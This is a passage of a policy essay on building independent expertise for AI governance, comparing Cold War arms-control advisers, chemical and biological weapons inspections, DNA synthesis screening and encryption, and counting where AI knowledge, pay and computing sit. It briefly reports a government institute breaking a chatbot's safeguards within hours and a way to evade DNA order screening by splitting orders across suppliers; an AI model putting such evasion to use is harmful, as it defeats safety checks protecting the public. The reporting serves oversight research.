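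The best defence of the older view is that these men were open about their weapons work and opposed the government anyway. In July 1969 Garwin wrote to every US senator against Safeguard, the Nixon administration's replacement for Sentinel. In the letter he said he had "contributed to the development of the concepts used in Safeguard", and he called on other scientists and engineers to speak out. *The Secret Hans* (Garwin, 2006), a talk for Bethe's centenary, describes their work on nuclear weapons at Los Alamos in the summer of 1951. Opposition also had consequences. Nixon abolished his science advisory committee in 1973, after Garwin and others had publicly criticised his plans for missile defence and a supersonic airliner. He would have had little reason to abolish it if he had been hearing only what he wanted to hear.

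This reply answers the charge of secrecy about the work better than the charge about pay. A senator who read Garwin's letter learned what he had worked on, but not necessarily who had paid him for it.

The missile defence debate also shows why a field needs people with inside knowledge. Joel Primack and von Hippel recount in their 1974 book *Advice and Dissent* that officials publicly misrepresented the confidential advice they had received on Sentinel and Safeguard. Only someone who knew the advice could tell that the officials were wrong. The physicist Ralph Lapp spoke as a former insider. Time magazine reported that he had worked on the Manhattan Project and then for years as a nuclear specialist for the Defense Department, and that he cut all his ties to government projects before he attacked the missile defence plan. He could leave and remain an expert because he had already learned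 the subject, and it was not changing quickly.

### What the dispute means for AI

Adler and Wilson could both be right. The strategists of the 1960s had influence because they worked inside the government and its contractors, but working there could also have limited what they were willing to propose. Anyone who wants to copy the model for AI therefore has to consider both whether people with power will listen to the experts and who pays them.

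If Adler is right, field-builders need experts whom a government will listen to and a government that can act on their advice. The United States government was the only American customer for a missile defence, so once it decided against a large one, the contractors had nobody else to sell it to. With AI, companies decide which models to train and release, so even after an adviser convinces a president, the government still has to bind the companies, usually through a law. Experts could try to persuade the companies directly, but then they would depend on the companies' goodwill.

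Wilson's history is a warning about experts who take money from the industry they judge. Such payments are harder to avoid in AI than they were in arms control. Bethe had a professorship at Cornell and could have lived without consulting fees. Many people who know how to train frontier models learned by working for a company that trains them, and have no comparable post to go to. Company researchers on a year's leave might substitute for retired weapons scientists like Hecker, but they may also hold shares in their employer that could be worth far more to them than any consulting fee.

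Wilson told the Harvard Gazette that he suspects some of the most influential R&D elites now come from Silicon Valley. He added that many of the Cold War arrangements were hidden from the public, and that it could take a future historian to understand today's.

Matias is bolder, and his August 2026 essay lists topics in Wilson's book that could "easily apply" to debates about AI. The list mixes claims about money with other kinds of similarity.

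| Parallel that Matias draws | Evidence from the Cold War | Evidence he gives for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists hide their investments in an industry, or their consulting for it | Letters and payment records in Wilson's book; Bernstein disputes the case of Garwin | No named person or payment |
| Technologists argue that only more research on dangerous systems can protect society | The doctrine of development without deployment | Similar arguments |
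| Insiders give a key word whatever meaning suits them | Wilson's account of "stability" | A suggestion that "safety" and "alignment" might work the same way |
| The media make heroes of insiders who go on profiting | Bethe and Garwin, whose motives are in dispute | No named case |
| The public opposes dangerous facilities near people's homes | Opposition to interceptors in the suburbs | A similar movement; money is not the issue |

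Matias documents no financial ties on the AI side, so his claims about hidden consulting and profitable dissent are hypotheses. A researcher could test them by collecting the salaries, grants, shares and fees of people who advise governments on AI, and comparing these with the advice they give. Much of the dependence in AI can be found without an archive, because safety researchers at AI companies usually name their employer on their papers. Readers can take that interest into account, which they could not do when a physicist presented himself as a professor and did not mention his contracts. Disclosure may not be enough, however. Matias says that in Wilson's account, even conflict-of-interest policies ended up protecting the network from accountability.

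Matias also wonders whether famous people who warn of future AI catastrophes want to recreate the military-industrial complex and its job security. One way to examine this suspicion is to look at what they ask for. Wilson's advisers wanted more research money for the institutions they served. A scientist who says that a company must build the most powerful models to learn how to make them safe is making a comparable request, whether or not the scientist is correct. The comparison fits badly when the person wants companies to stop building such models, because a halt would reduce the industry's income.

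Matias cites a review of Wilson's book for the US Naval Institute, in which Commander Michael Axel argues that policymakers have had to rely on experts' forecasts because states rarely use nuclear weapons. Matias thinks technologists encourage the same reliance when they direct attention to speculative harms. The parallel is close for a catastrophe that has not happened, since an official has few ways to check an expert who may have a stake in the answer. Many other questions about AI are different because companies have already deployed it widely. An outsider can measure whether a hiring tool treats applicants fairly without having worked for the firm that made it, and others can repeat the measurement. Training people to do such tests would make the field less dependent on insiders, at least for harms that already occur.

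Matias acknowledges that he and other scientists outside the industry are also making a financial argument when they call for independent evaluation. He wants stable middle-class jobs for evaluators in government, non-profits, universities and auditing firms, like those that already exist for people who evaluate medicines, cars and food. Arms control had some of these jobs, in the university centres that Ford and MacArthur paid for. An auditing firm that depends on fees from AI companies, and needs their permission to see their models, would have much the same problem as a physicist on a missile contract. A fellowship could have it too, if most of its graduates hope to work for those companies or its donor owns shares in them.

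## Historical cases in which companies held the knowledge

Private organisations ran much of the American nuclear weapons complex on government-owned sites, so officials were never the only people who knew how to make a bomb. During the Second World War, the chemical company Du Pont built and operated the reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, that made plutonium. A subsidiary of the telephone company AT&T managed the weapons laboratory at Sandia from 1949 to 1993. The University of California managed Los Alamos for more than sixty years and employed Siegfried Hecker when he directed it.

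Officials controlled who else could learn what the nuclear weapons contractors knew. Vermeer (2024) notes in the RAND study *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* that the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a federal commission ownership of all fissionable material and the related technical information. The government also decided what the laboratories worked on. When it cleared a professor to study a weapon design, the contractor could not exclude her to protect its sales. A frontier AI company, by contrast, decides whom to admit and what to build unless the law requires otherwise. For training experts, who controls access to the knowledge matters more than who employs the people who have it.

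In other fields too, companies have controlled knowledge that governments needed, and writers on AI keep returning to a few of these fields. Vermeer chose genetic engineering and encryption, along with nuclear technology and the internet, mainly because influential people were already proposing to copy how governments had handled them. Because the cases were not chosen at random, they can show why companies shared knowledge on particular occasions, but not how often companies do so. They also leave out industries such as medicines, where a regulator can keep a product off the market until its maker hands over the data.

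### The chemical weapons treaty

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993, bans countries from making, keeping or using chemical weapons. Checking compliance meant inspecting private factories, because nearly all the ingredients of these weapons also have commercial uses. Thiodiglycol, a solvent in ballpoint pen ink, turns into mustard agent in one step. The United States alone had about 20,000 chemical plants, according to *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, which then advised Congress on technology. The companies, unlike most diplomats, knew how these plants worked and what a visitor could learn by walking through one.

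Some American chemical companies made chemical weapons in the First World War, and the industry then lobbied successfully against Senate ratification of the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of such weapons. Public anger over napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange during the Vietnam War changed the industry's position. In 1978 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members owned more than 90 per cent of the country's chemical capacity, began to support a ban on chemical weapons. Its members no longer made them, so a ban would not reduce their sales. They also wanted good publicity and a part in writing the treaty.

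The association then put diplomats in regular contact with the industry. Senior executives from ten large companies formed a working group, which met US officials to discuss unresolved issues. In September 1989, a conference in Canberra brought the negotiators together with representatives of about 95 per cent of the world's chemical production capacity. Afterwards, an international industry forum met regularly in Geneva, where the talks took place. National Authority CWC's *Genesis and Historical Development*, an Indian government history, dates the industry's active part in the talks to 1986. Will Carpenter, who chaired the American working group, said that good communication had allowed the industry "to bring the diplomats to reality" about what a technically sound treaty needed.

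The association's top priorities in the talks were to protect trade secrets and keep the burden on business reasonable, according to the Federation of American Scientists briefing *Industry, business support CWC*. Even so, in June 1991 the industry proposed wider inspections than governments would accept, with random visits to any plant in the world that could make chemical weapons or their ingredients. This would have spread a burden that otherwise fell mostly on Western companies. The US government supported the idea at first, then narrowed it to keep inspectors away from sensitive military sites.

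The companies' association also held seven full trial inspections at chemical facilities, according to the Federation's briefing. A United Nations list of documents from the talks includes an Australian paper of February 1992 on another trial. Such trials can pass on tacit knowledge by showing inspectors how long it takes to follow a process through a real plant and showing managers which requests would expose something valuable.

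The resulting rules rely partly on managed access, which lets a site protect secrets unrelated to compliance during an inspection. For a routine visit to a plant that makes key ingredients of chemical weapons, inspectors give 48 hours' notice and may stay for up to 96 hours. For plants that make more common chemicals, they give five days' notice and stay for one day. None of these sites has to accept more than two routine visits a year. Staff can use the notice period to work out what would help a competitor and to cover sensitive equipment. Inspectors have a right to enter some areas but must negotiate access to others, and a government can settle the terms for a particular plant in advance. If another country demands a special inspection of a suspected site, a host country that hides something must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors by other means.

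The Office of Technology Assessment thought that companies could manage the risk of espionage in this way if they prepared carefully. It pointed out that spies have many other methods, so inspections might add little to the risk. This was a forecast, since nobody had yet carried out an inspection under the treaty.

The Chemical Weapons Convention monitored private plants more extensively than any earlier treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, and the monitoring created careers. The treaty's organisation in The Hague employs international civil servants to compile data on chemical plants and inspect them, and every member country needs an office to deal with its own companies. *Civil Society, Chemical Industry and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2012) gives civil society groups much of the credit for the treaty. Trapp's own career as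 a researcher at a peace institute in Stockholm, a senior planning officer at the treaty organisation and an independent consultant is an example of the jobs that followed.

### The biological weapons protocol

Governments tried to do something similar for biological weapons and failed. In 1995 members of the Biological Weapons Convention began to negotiate a protocol that would make countries declare relevant facilities and accept visits to some of them. *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* (Whitehair and Brugger) reported that the talks collapsed in the summer of 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. Other governments knew that Washington disliked the text, but according to *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control* (Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau, 2002), few expected it to reject the whole form of the negotiations as well.

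Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, explained the decision in a speech on 25 July, which the State Department published as *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would "Not Achieve its Objectives"* (International Information Programs, 2001). He argued mainly that the inspections would not work. The ingredients of chemical weapons are toxic and corrosive, so plants that make them need recognisable equipment, and there are few such plants for economic reasons. Governments could list them all, and a plant missing from the list would arouse suspicion. In biology, almost any facility of some size could switch to weapons work. Mahley put the number of relevant American sites in the thousands, if not the tens of thousands, and said it kept changing. Inspectors would see only a sample of a sample, mostly in countries unlikely to cheat.

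Mahley also raised the risk that inspections would expose business secrets. The capacity of a drug or biotechnology plant can reveal how large a market its owner expects, and the layout can show why production is efficient. A company could hide these details as a chemical manufacturer would, but Mahley thought an inspector might still infer them. Hiding them could also do harm, because a competitor or a hostile government might present the concealment as evidence of guilt.

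Mahley's remaining security concern was biodefence, or research on protection against biological weapons. The United States had described the most extensive biodefence programme of any country in the talks, so he thought it had the most to lose. The Institute for Policy Studies' *A Costly US Mistake on Germ Weapons* suggests that Washington may instead have wanted to avoid embarrassment. It reports that Mahley had recently told Congress that some American agencies did biological work that could "raise ambiguities" about its purpose.

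At a press conference the same day, Mahley denied that lobbying by drug companies had decided the matter and said the United States had considered the convention unverifiable since 1991 (International Information Programs, *Mahley News Conference on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001). A negotiator would probably have denied it whether or not it was true, but some evidence supports him. The American drug makers' trade association had accepted yearly declarations and investigations of suspected violations, so the government rejected more than the industry did. European drug companies had secrets too, and Mahley acknowledged that European governments were on balance willing to accept the draft. In *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001) called the American reasoning illogical.

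Doubts about whether the inspections would work and the wish to protect biodefence probably mattered more than trade secrets. The companies influenced the outcome less directly, by pressing for strong managed access, which weakened the proposed inspections and made them easier to dismiss as useless.

### Why chemical companies cooperated and drug companies resisted

The American trade associations for drugs and biotechnology both supported ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which provides for inspections, according to FAS's *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*. Drug companies had less to fear from these inspections because chemical inspectors look for particular compounds. A biological inspector may want to know which microbe a company grows, but the microbe can itself be the secret, and anyone who takes away a live sample can grow more of it.

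Chemical companies also stood to lose money if their government stayed out of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The treaty restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that have not joined, and it was due to take effect once 65 countries had ratified it, with or without the United States. FAS's *Business backs the CWC* records that Fred Webber, president of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, warned senators that American companies could lose hundreds of millions of dollars in overseas sales. The biological protocol needed consensus, so when the United States rejected it, no agreement took effect anywhere and American drug companies lost no markets.

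The chemical and drug industries had different experiences of inspection. Chemical companies ran their own trial inspections and could adjust the rules afterwards. In February 1994, Russian officials visited a Pfizer plant in Indiana under a separate arrangement among Russia, Britain and the United States. The State Department handled the visit badly, and the drug industry became more wary of foreign inspectors.

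The government's attitude may explain most of the difference. In 1984 the United States proposed mandatory inspections on demand in the chemical talks, so companies could expect a treaty and had good reason to help write it. Drug companies dealt with a government that did not think anyone could verify a biological treaty. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, describes a "golden rule" of such agreements, under which a country that wants to inspect foreign plants must open its own to the same inspections. An administration that expected to learn little from visits to Russian or Iranian plants had no reason to make Pfizer accept visits in return. Mahley returned to the subject in 2010, and Dando and Whitby (2025) report that the American concerns included that many people saw the chemical treaty as the model for biology.

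Governments' own secrets hindered both negotiations. American negotiators in the chemical talks often spoke of protecting companies, but the Pentagon was harder to satisfy than the companies were. The Office of Technology Assessment found that protecting national-security information had been a much greater problem than protecting companies.

### Recombinant DNA and gene synthesis

Asilomar is a weaker precedent for AI than it looks, because companies held little of the knowledge. In 1975, most of the people who could do recombinant DNA experiments worked in universities, and Genentech, the pioneer of the biotechnology industry, did not yet exist. The US National Institutes of Health issued research guidelines the following year, but these bound only institutions that took its money for such work. Companies without that funding could follow them voluntarily, and many did. Vermeer cites a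 participant's recollection that industrial laboratories had also observed the earlier halt. He also lists private leadership of research as a similarity between genetic engineering and AI, but that describes today's biotechnology industry better than the scientists at Asilomar.

Agreement within the profession became harder to keep as the field grew and the questions became more ethical than technical. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first babies with edited genes. He had broken Chinese regulations and ignored public warnings from other scientists. Vermeer reports that some researchers knew what he was doing and did not stop him.

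Gene synthesis is a better test, since companies do control it. They make DNA to order for laboratories, and a customer could ask for the genes of a dangerous virus. Many suppliers therefore screen orders by comparing each one with known dangerous sequences and checking who is buying. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces the American rules from voluntary guidance in 2010 to an executive order in 2023 that made screening a condition of federal funding. A 2025 executive order cancelled that requirement and left the future of screening uncertain.

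NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains a policy that the White House issued on 5 November 2026. Anyone with federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers and use software tested by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA. They must also report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. Privately funded laboratories can still buy from anyone, although bills now before Congress would extend screening to the whole market.

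Biologists found weaknesses in the policy within days. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the journal Science, quotes several of them. Kevin Esvelt of MIT pointed out that an attacker could order many short pieces of DNA from different suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy does not cover machines already in use, and that people can alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch. They could identify these weaknesses without a company's permission because the biology is public.

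Outsiders can also test a company's screening by ordering a disguised dangerous sequence and seeing whether the company sends it. NIST will test suppliers under the new policy, which should give people with both biological and security skills steady work. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that NIST will receive enough money for the testing. Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, has set goals for 2030 that more than 80 per cent of suppliers screen both orders and customers and that 90 per cent recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*).

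NTI reports that the largest American suppliers want a law that covers the whole market. Screening costs money, so a supplier that skips it can charge less. In June 2026, scientists, technologists and former White House officials also called for mandatory screening in an open letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (GEN, 2026). In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) says industry support is one reason screening has gained political momentum, but warns of regulatory capture, in which companies gain control of the rules that bind them. Independent testers would be one protection against this, provided suppliers do not pay them.

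### Encryption

Expertise in encryption started inside government and spread outwards. According to Vermeer, the US Defense Department was practically the only American user of encryption until the 1970s. Then academics with government research grants invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, tried unsuccessfully to stop the grants. It also warned an engineering society that a planned symposium would break arms export rules. The press portrayed this as harassment of scientists, and Congress held hearings.

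In 1979 the agency tried talking to the academics instead, and the two sides agreed that some research needed a limited national security review. This consensus faded over the next two decades as banks, hospitals and online shops came to need encryption and companies felt shut out of decisions about it. The government kept restricting exports of strong encryption until the late 1990s. According to Vermeer, determined foreign users obtained it anyway, while American companies lost sales. Some products included deliberately weak encryption for export, which left security holes that engineers were still finding in 2023.

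The same spread of knowledge gave the country independent experts. In 1996 a National Research Council committee concluded that the benefits of wider encryption outweighed the harms, and the export controls largely disappeared within a few years. Most of the committee's members had classified briefings, but they decided that the public could debate the policy reasonably without secret information. Such a debate was possible because the mathematics was public and many people outside government understood it.

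Vermeer takes encryption as a warning against AI rules that depend on controlling software or model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The warning applies well to models that anyone can download. It applies less well to the most advanced unreleased models, because two or three academics with a modest grant could reinvent cryptography but could not train a frontier model. AI knowledge may therefore stay inside companies longer than knowledge of encryption stayed inside government, and independent expertise may take longer to grow.

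### Which conditions AI companies meet

Frontier AI companies meet some of the conditions that brought the chemical industry into the talks. There are few of them, so one working group could include them all. They care about public opinion, and some have already given outside evaluators access. Their data centres are large and recognisable, like chemical plants, although what an inspector could learn from the chips inside is a separate technical question.

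AI companies do not meet the condition on income, because a limit on frontier models would restrict what they sell. Chemical companies had stopped making weapons before they supported a ban, and the treaty left most of their products alone. Gene-synthesis companies are closer to the position of AI companies, since screening raises the cost of their product. The large suppliers accept that cost if their rivals have to pay it too, and an AI company might accept outside scrutiny if its rivals had to as well. It would have a further reason to accept if refusing meant losing a market. AI has no trade penalty like the chemical treaty's, but the government of a large market could create one by admitting only models whose makers open themselves to outside experts. Hopkins thinks American rules on market access may spread DNA screening abroad in much the same way.

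An AI company's secrets are more like a drug maker's than a chemical manufacturer's. Covering the machines would not stop a visitor from remembering a training method and using it elsewhere. Managed access would have to work differently, for example by letting an evaluator test a model without copying it or seeing how the company trained it. That would protect the company, but the evaluator would learn little about how people build such models, which is the kind of tacit knowledge that retired weapons scientists brought to the universities. If armed forces come to depend on AI companies, governments may also restrict what visitors see, as they did in the chemical talks.

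Field-builders could copy the trial inspections of chemical companies without waiting for a treaty. A foundation could pay academics, engineers and former officials to spend a week inspecting a willing AI company under agreed rules, and then publish a list of what they could not check. The group would learn by doing the work, and later negotiators would know which rules had failed. But chemical companies volunteered for their trials when they expected a treaty, and an AI company that expects no law has less reason to volunteer.

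## Counts: where AI knowledge and the people who have it are

An academic who spends a week inspecting an AI company will learn more if she already knows how people build frontier models. Most people with this knowledge work for companies. Several counts show how concentrated the knowledge has become, although none measures it directly.

### Leading models and new doctorates

Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025, or 91.6 per cent, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly collection of statistics from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. Universities produced one alone and five with companies, and other organisations produced the remaining two. OpenAI accounted for 19, Google for 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba for 11.

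These numbers come from a dataset that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles by hand. Its staff include a model if it advanced the state of the art, was historically important or was cited many times, so different judges would get a somewhat different share. They cannot count models that a company keeps secret for its own use, which probably makes the companies' lead look smaller than it is. But a company gets full credit for a model that relies partly on university research.

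New PhDs are spread less unevenly across sectors. The Computing Research Association's annual survey of North American universities found that 288 new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada took jobs in industry in 2024, 145 in academia and nine in government. Stanford HAI gives industry's share as both 65 per cent and 62.75 per cent. The lower figure also counts graduates who became self-employed, found no job or gave some other answer.

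Industry's share has fallen from 77 per cent in 2022, because the number of graduates joining companies hardly changed while the number entering academia rose from 79 to 145. A university centre that wants young AI specialists therefore has more to choose from than it did four years ago. But the survey covers only first jobs, in two countries. It leaves out professors who later join companies and engineers without doctorates, and these people may hold much of the knowledge of how to train a frontier model.

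### Pay in companies, universities and government

Epoch AI estimates that AI researchers can earn from about $50,000 a year as postdocs to more than $30 million as stars at frontier companies. The low figure comes from National Science Foundation data and the high one from news reports, which probably over-represent the largest offers. The data for ordinary researchers at OpenAI comes from Levels.fyi, a website that collects pay data.

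Government pay is much nearer the bottom. Staff at the UK AI Security Institute, apart from senior leaders, can earn up to £145,000 (about $195,000), according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The highest regular US federal pay grade tops out at almost the same amount, $195,200, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, although special rules let some agencies pay more. A government can therefore outbid a university for a postdoc but is unlikely to outbid a company for the same person.

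Yearly pay also leaves out later gains on shares, which can be so large that few people could afford to give them up to be independent. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who helped found the British institute, had backed Anthropic early and sold his stake after he joined, to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and the New York Times reported in May 2026 that it could soon be worth $900 billion.

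### The British and American institutes

The AI Security Institute tests advanced models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. The New York Times reports that it has roughly 100 employees, but the institute lists more than 100 technical staff, plus others who work on policy, operations and strategy. Its American counterpart is part of NIST, the US standards agency. That body began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

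Comparisons of the two budgets vary because writers count different things. Congress gave the American centre $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, as in the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. That is about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the ratio at a little under six to one because it adds half of a $10 million loan from another government fund to the American total. Both ratios imply that Britain spends $80 million to $90 million a year. The New York Times reports £360 million, or about $480 million, for the British institute, but that would last five or six years at this rate, so it isn't comparable to one year of American spending.

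Several groups think CAISI needs far more money. The Institute for Progress estimates that carrying out all of its tasks under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan would cost $84 million a year. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged centre costing $67 million to $155 million a year, plus at least $155 million to set up. NIST has requested $28 million for 2027.

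Figures for CAISSI's staff are rougher. Transformer reported that the British institute had more than three times as many people in July 2026, which suggests that CAISSI had a few dozen. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists 93 AI positions, but these cover all of the agency's work on AI.

At the end of September 2026 none of the centre's six teams was hiring, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*. Employees must also be US citizens. According to Stanford HAI, 55 per cent of the people who earned AI software doctorates at American universities in 2024 were not US residents, so the citizenship rule excludes most of that year's graduates. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), and the head of NIST was running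 the centre in addition to his own job.

### Why published papers do not close the gap

Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models released in 2025 and made it open source for only four. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of parameters (weights), the amount of training data or the length of training for several of their largest models. Which country appears to have the most AI knowledge depends on whether one counts papers or models. China leads in AI publications and citations, but American organisations released 50 notable models in 2025 to China's 30.

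Outsiders also practise on different problems from the ones companies work on. In discussing how to test whether AI agents can do AI research, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, notes that an agent might do well on "textbook" or "toy" problems and still be unable to improve the highly optimised algorithms at the frontier. A student who learned from the same public problems could have the same difficulty.

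Full disclosure would still leave out tacit knowledge. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, sociologists at the University of Edinburgh, studied this kind of knowledge among nuclear weapons designers in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). American designers told them that computer simulations only approximated a nuclear explosion. Designers had to judge how far to trust a simulation, and they learned to do this by working beside older designers and comparing predictions with test results.

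The history of other countries' bombs supports the designers' account. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and Britain had scientists in it. Both still took longer than the Americans to build a first bomb, though they also had less money. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if designers stopped working and trained no successors, much of the knowledge would disappear even if the documents survived. A government that later wanted the bomb would partly have to reinvent it.

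Much of AI is easier to learn from a distance. Textbooks cover the mathematics of neural networks, and a student can train a small model on a rented chip. Tacit knowledge matters more as training runs get larger. Some faults appear only when thousands of chips work together for weeks, and engineers have to decide whether to stop the run, return to an earlier point or wait. They also have to guess which results from small experiments will hold in a large one. Epoch AI mentions this kind of "research taste", along with a knack for "yolo runs", in which a team tries many untested changes in one big training run. It offers both as a possible but naive explanation of why companies pay a few researchers so much. Engineers learn from large runs much as weapons designers learned from nuclear tests, and very few organisations can afford them.

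Testing a model also takes tacit knowledge, but people can acquire it without working for the company that trained the model. According to the Institute for Progress, evaluators have to experiment to find the software setup in which a model performs best. They then read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning to check whether its solutions are real and whether it failed any question only because the question was flawed. Most policy experts probably need this experience more than experience of training models, since officials usually ask what a model can do. A lack of training experience would matter when a company explains why a model went wrong and the expert has to judge whether the explanation is plausible.

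### What a year of practice costs

Frontier researchers now do much of their work by directing AI agents, and anyone who wants to learn how to do this has to pay for the agents. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Over 220 working days, that comes to $528,000. According to the investor Tomasz Tunguz, the daily figure was $14 in late March and more than $600 in mid-August, when the typical OpenAI researcher was running four agents at once. Some researchers were already using over $7,000 a day by mid-August, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens*.

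Outsiders have much less money to work with. Research fellows are paid roughly what postdocs are. The British institute's Challenge Fund offers research grants of up to £200,000 per project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*.

| Source of money | Amount | What it buys at $2,400 per researcher per day |
|---|---|---|
| A postdoc's yearly pay | About $50,000 | 21 working days |
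| Top regular US federal salary | $195,200 | 81 working days |
| Largest Challenge Fund grant | £200,000, or about $269,000 | 112 working days |
| CAISSI's yearly appropriation | $10 million | A year for 19 researchers |

This comparison exaggerates what a trainee needs, because OpenAI's researchers use the agents to produce work and learn from them only incidentally. A policy fellow could learn a good deal from a tenth as much use, but that would still cost $52,800 a year, more than the postdoc's pay. OpenAI presumably runs its own models for less than the list price, while an outsider must pay it unless a company offers a discount or free access. The $528,000 also covers only the use of finished models, and training one costs far more.

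Public budgets have not kept up with this increase. The Institute for Progress made its estimate for CAISSI after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, and set aside 8 per cent of staff and overhead costs for computing, or roughly $30,000 a year for each technical employee. That allowance was generous compared with the median OpenAI researcher's AI use in late March, which cost about $3,000 a year. At $2,400 a day, the allowance would last less than three weeks.

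Testers cannot safely rely on cheaper tests, either. The AI Security Institute warned in July that these can understate what a model can do, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

A government could pay for practice directly, as the US Defense Department once paid for university seismology. *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* (Kelley, 2026) describes a new centre meant to widen researchers' access to computing power. The centre would do more for AI governance if it took applications from policy fellows as well as computer scientists.

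### Learning outside the companies

Open-weight models are the cheapest to practise on. Their developers publish the trained weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them without permission. A fellow can study such a model's internal workings, retrain it on new material or test how easily she can remove its safeguards. She cannot do most of this with a model she can use only through a company's website. Government testers also work on open-weight models. NIST, for example, has published an assessment of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. An open-weight model may be less capable than the best closed ones, but someone who has learned to test it carefully can use most of the same skills on a stronger model.

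Weights alone do not show how a developer trained the model. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, also publishes the data and training code for its OLMo models. Stanford HAI reports that one of these, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, gets results comparable to those of xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, which it attributes to careful selection of the training data. People outside the frontier companies can evidently build a good model, and a student can follow how they did it, but she cannot get experience of the largest training runs from OLMo.

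Some people with that experience move into government. Geoffrey Irving, the British institute's chief scientist, led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, led OpenAI's governance team. Paul Christiano, who once led work on model alignment at OpenAI, was head of AI safety at the American centre in July. Many of the British institute's staff turned down pay packages worth millions, and some described their time there to the New York Times as a "tour of duty". Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, used the same phrase when he told Congress that the American centre needed money to recruit such people.

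In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took charge of the American centre. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Field-builders who worry that former company staff will favour their old employers should also expect governments to distrust such staff because of where they worked.

Public institutes also give their own staff experience with unreleased models, on terms that the companies largely set. The British institute was the only government body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to test Mythos, which the company had decided not to release publicly. The institute published its findings six days after the announcement. Its staff also broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. They found that recent models could complete a 32-step simulated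 attack on a company network much faster than a skilled human, who would need about 20 hours. People who do this work every week acquire tacit knowledge of how frontier models behave, but not of how to build them, because companies do not tell the institute how they train their best models.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on several recent models list flaws found by the British institute but none found by CAISSI, the American centre, according to Transformer. CAISSI may have reported some privately, since in June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments. It has also relied for some of its testing skills on Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models. The two formed a partnership in February 2025, and 20 months later Scale released a test of 600 questions about chemistry that has both peaceful and harmful uses. Scale's head of policy said in FedScoop's *Scale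 publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) that the company knew how to build good tests and the government understood the risks. Officials can learn from such a partnership, but what they learn depends on how much of the work they do themselves.

### Which mechanisms suffer most

The concentration of AI knowledge in private companies most limits the approach the Pentagon took with Jason, which was to give outsiders security clearances so they could learn its secrets, because a government can share only what it knows. Even the British institute, which works with the intelligence services and employs people who used to build frontier models, would have little to tell a cleared professor about current training methods.

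A university centre that wants an AI equivalent of Paul Doty, the Harvard chemist, has to hire someone whom companies would pay several times as much, and then fund her continued practice. Doty did not need half a million dollars a year to keep his knowledge of weapons current. The new PhDs who now choose academia can fill the junior posts, but few of them will have worked on a frontier training run.

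State-funded research can survive if it concentrates on questions outsiders can study. American seismologists learned to detect Soviet explosions without designing a bomb, and university researchers can use open-weight models to develop tests for AI. They would need a company's cooperation to try the tests on its unreleased models, and a much larger computing budget than most universities have.

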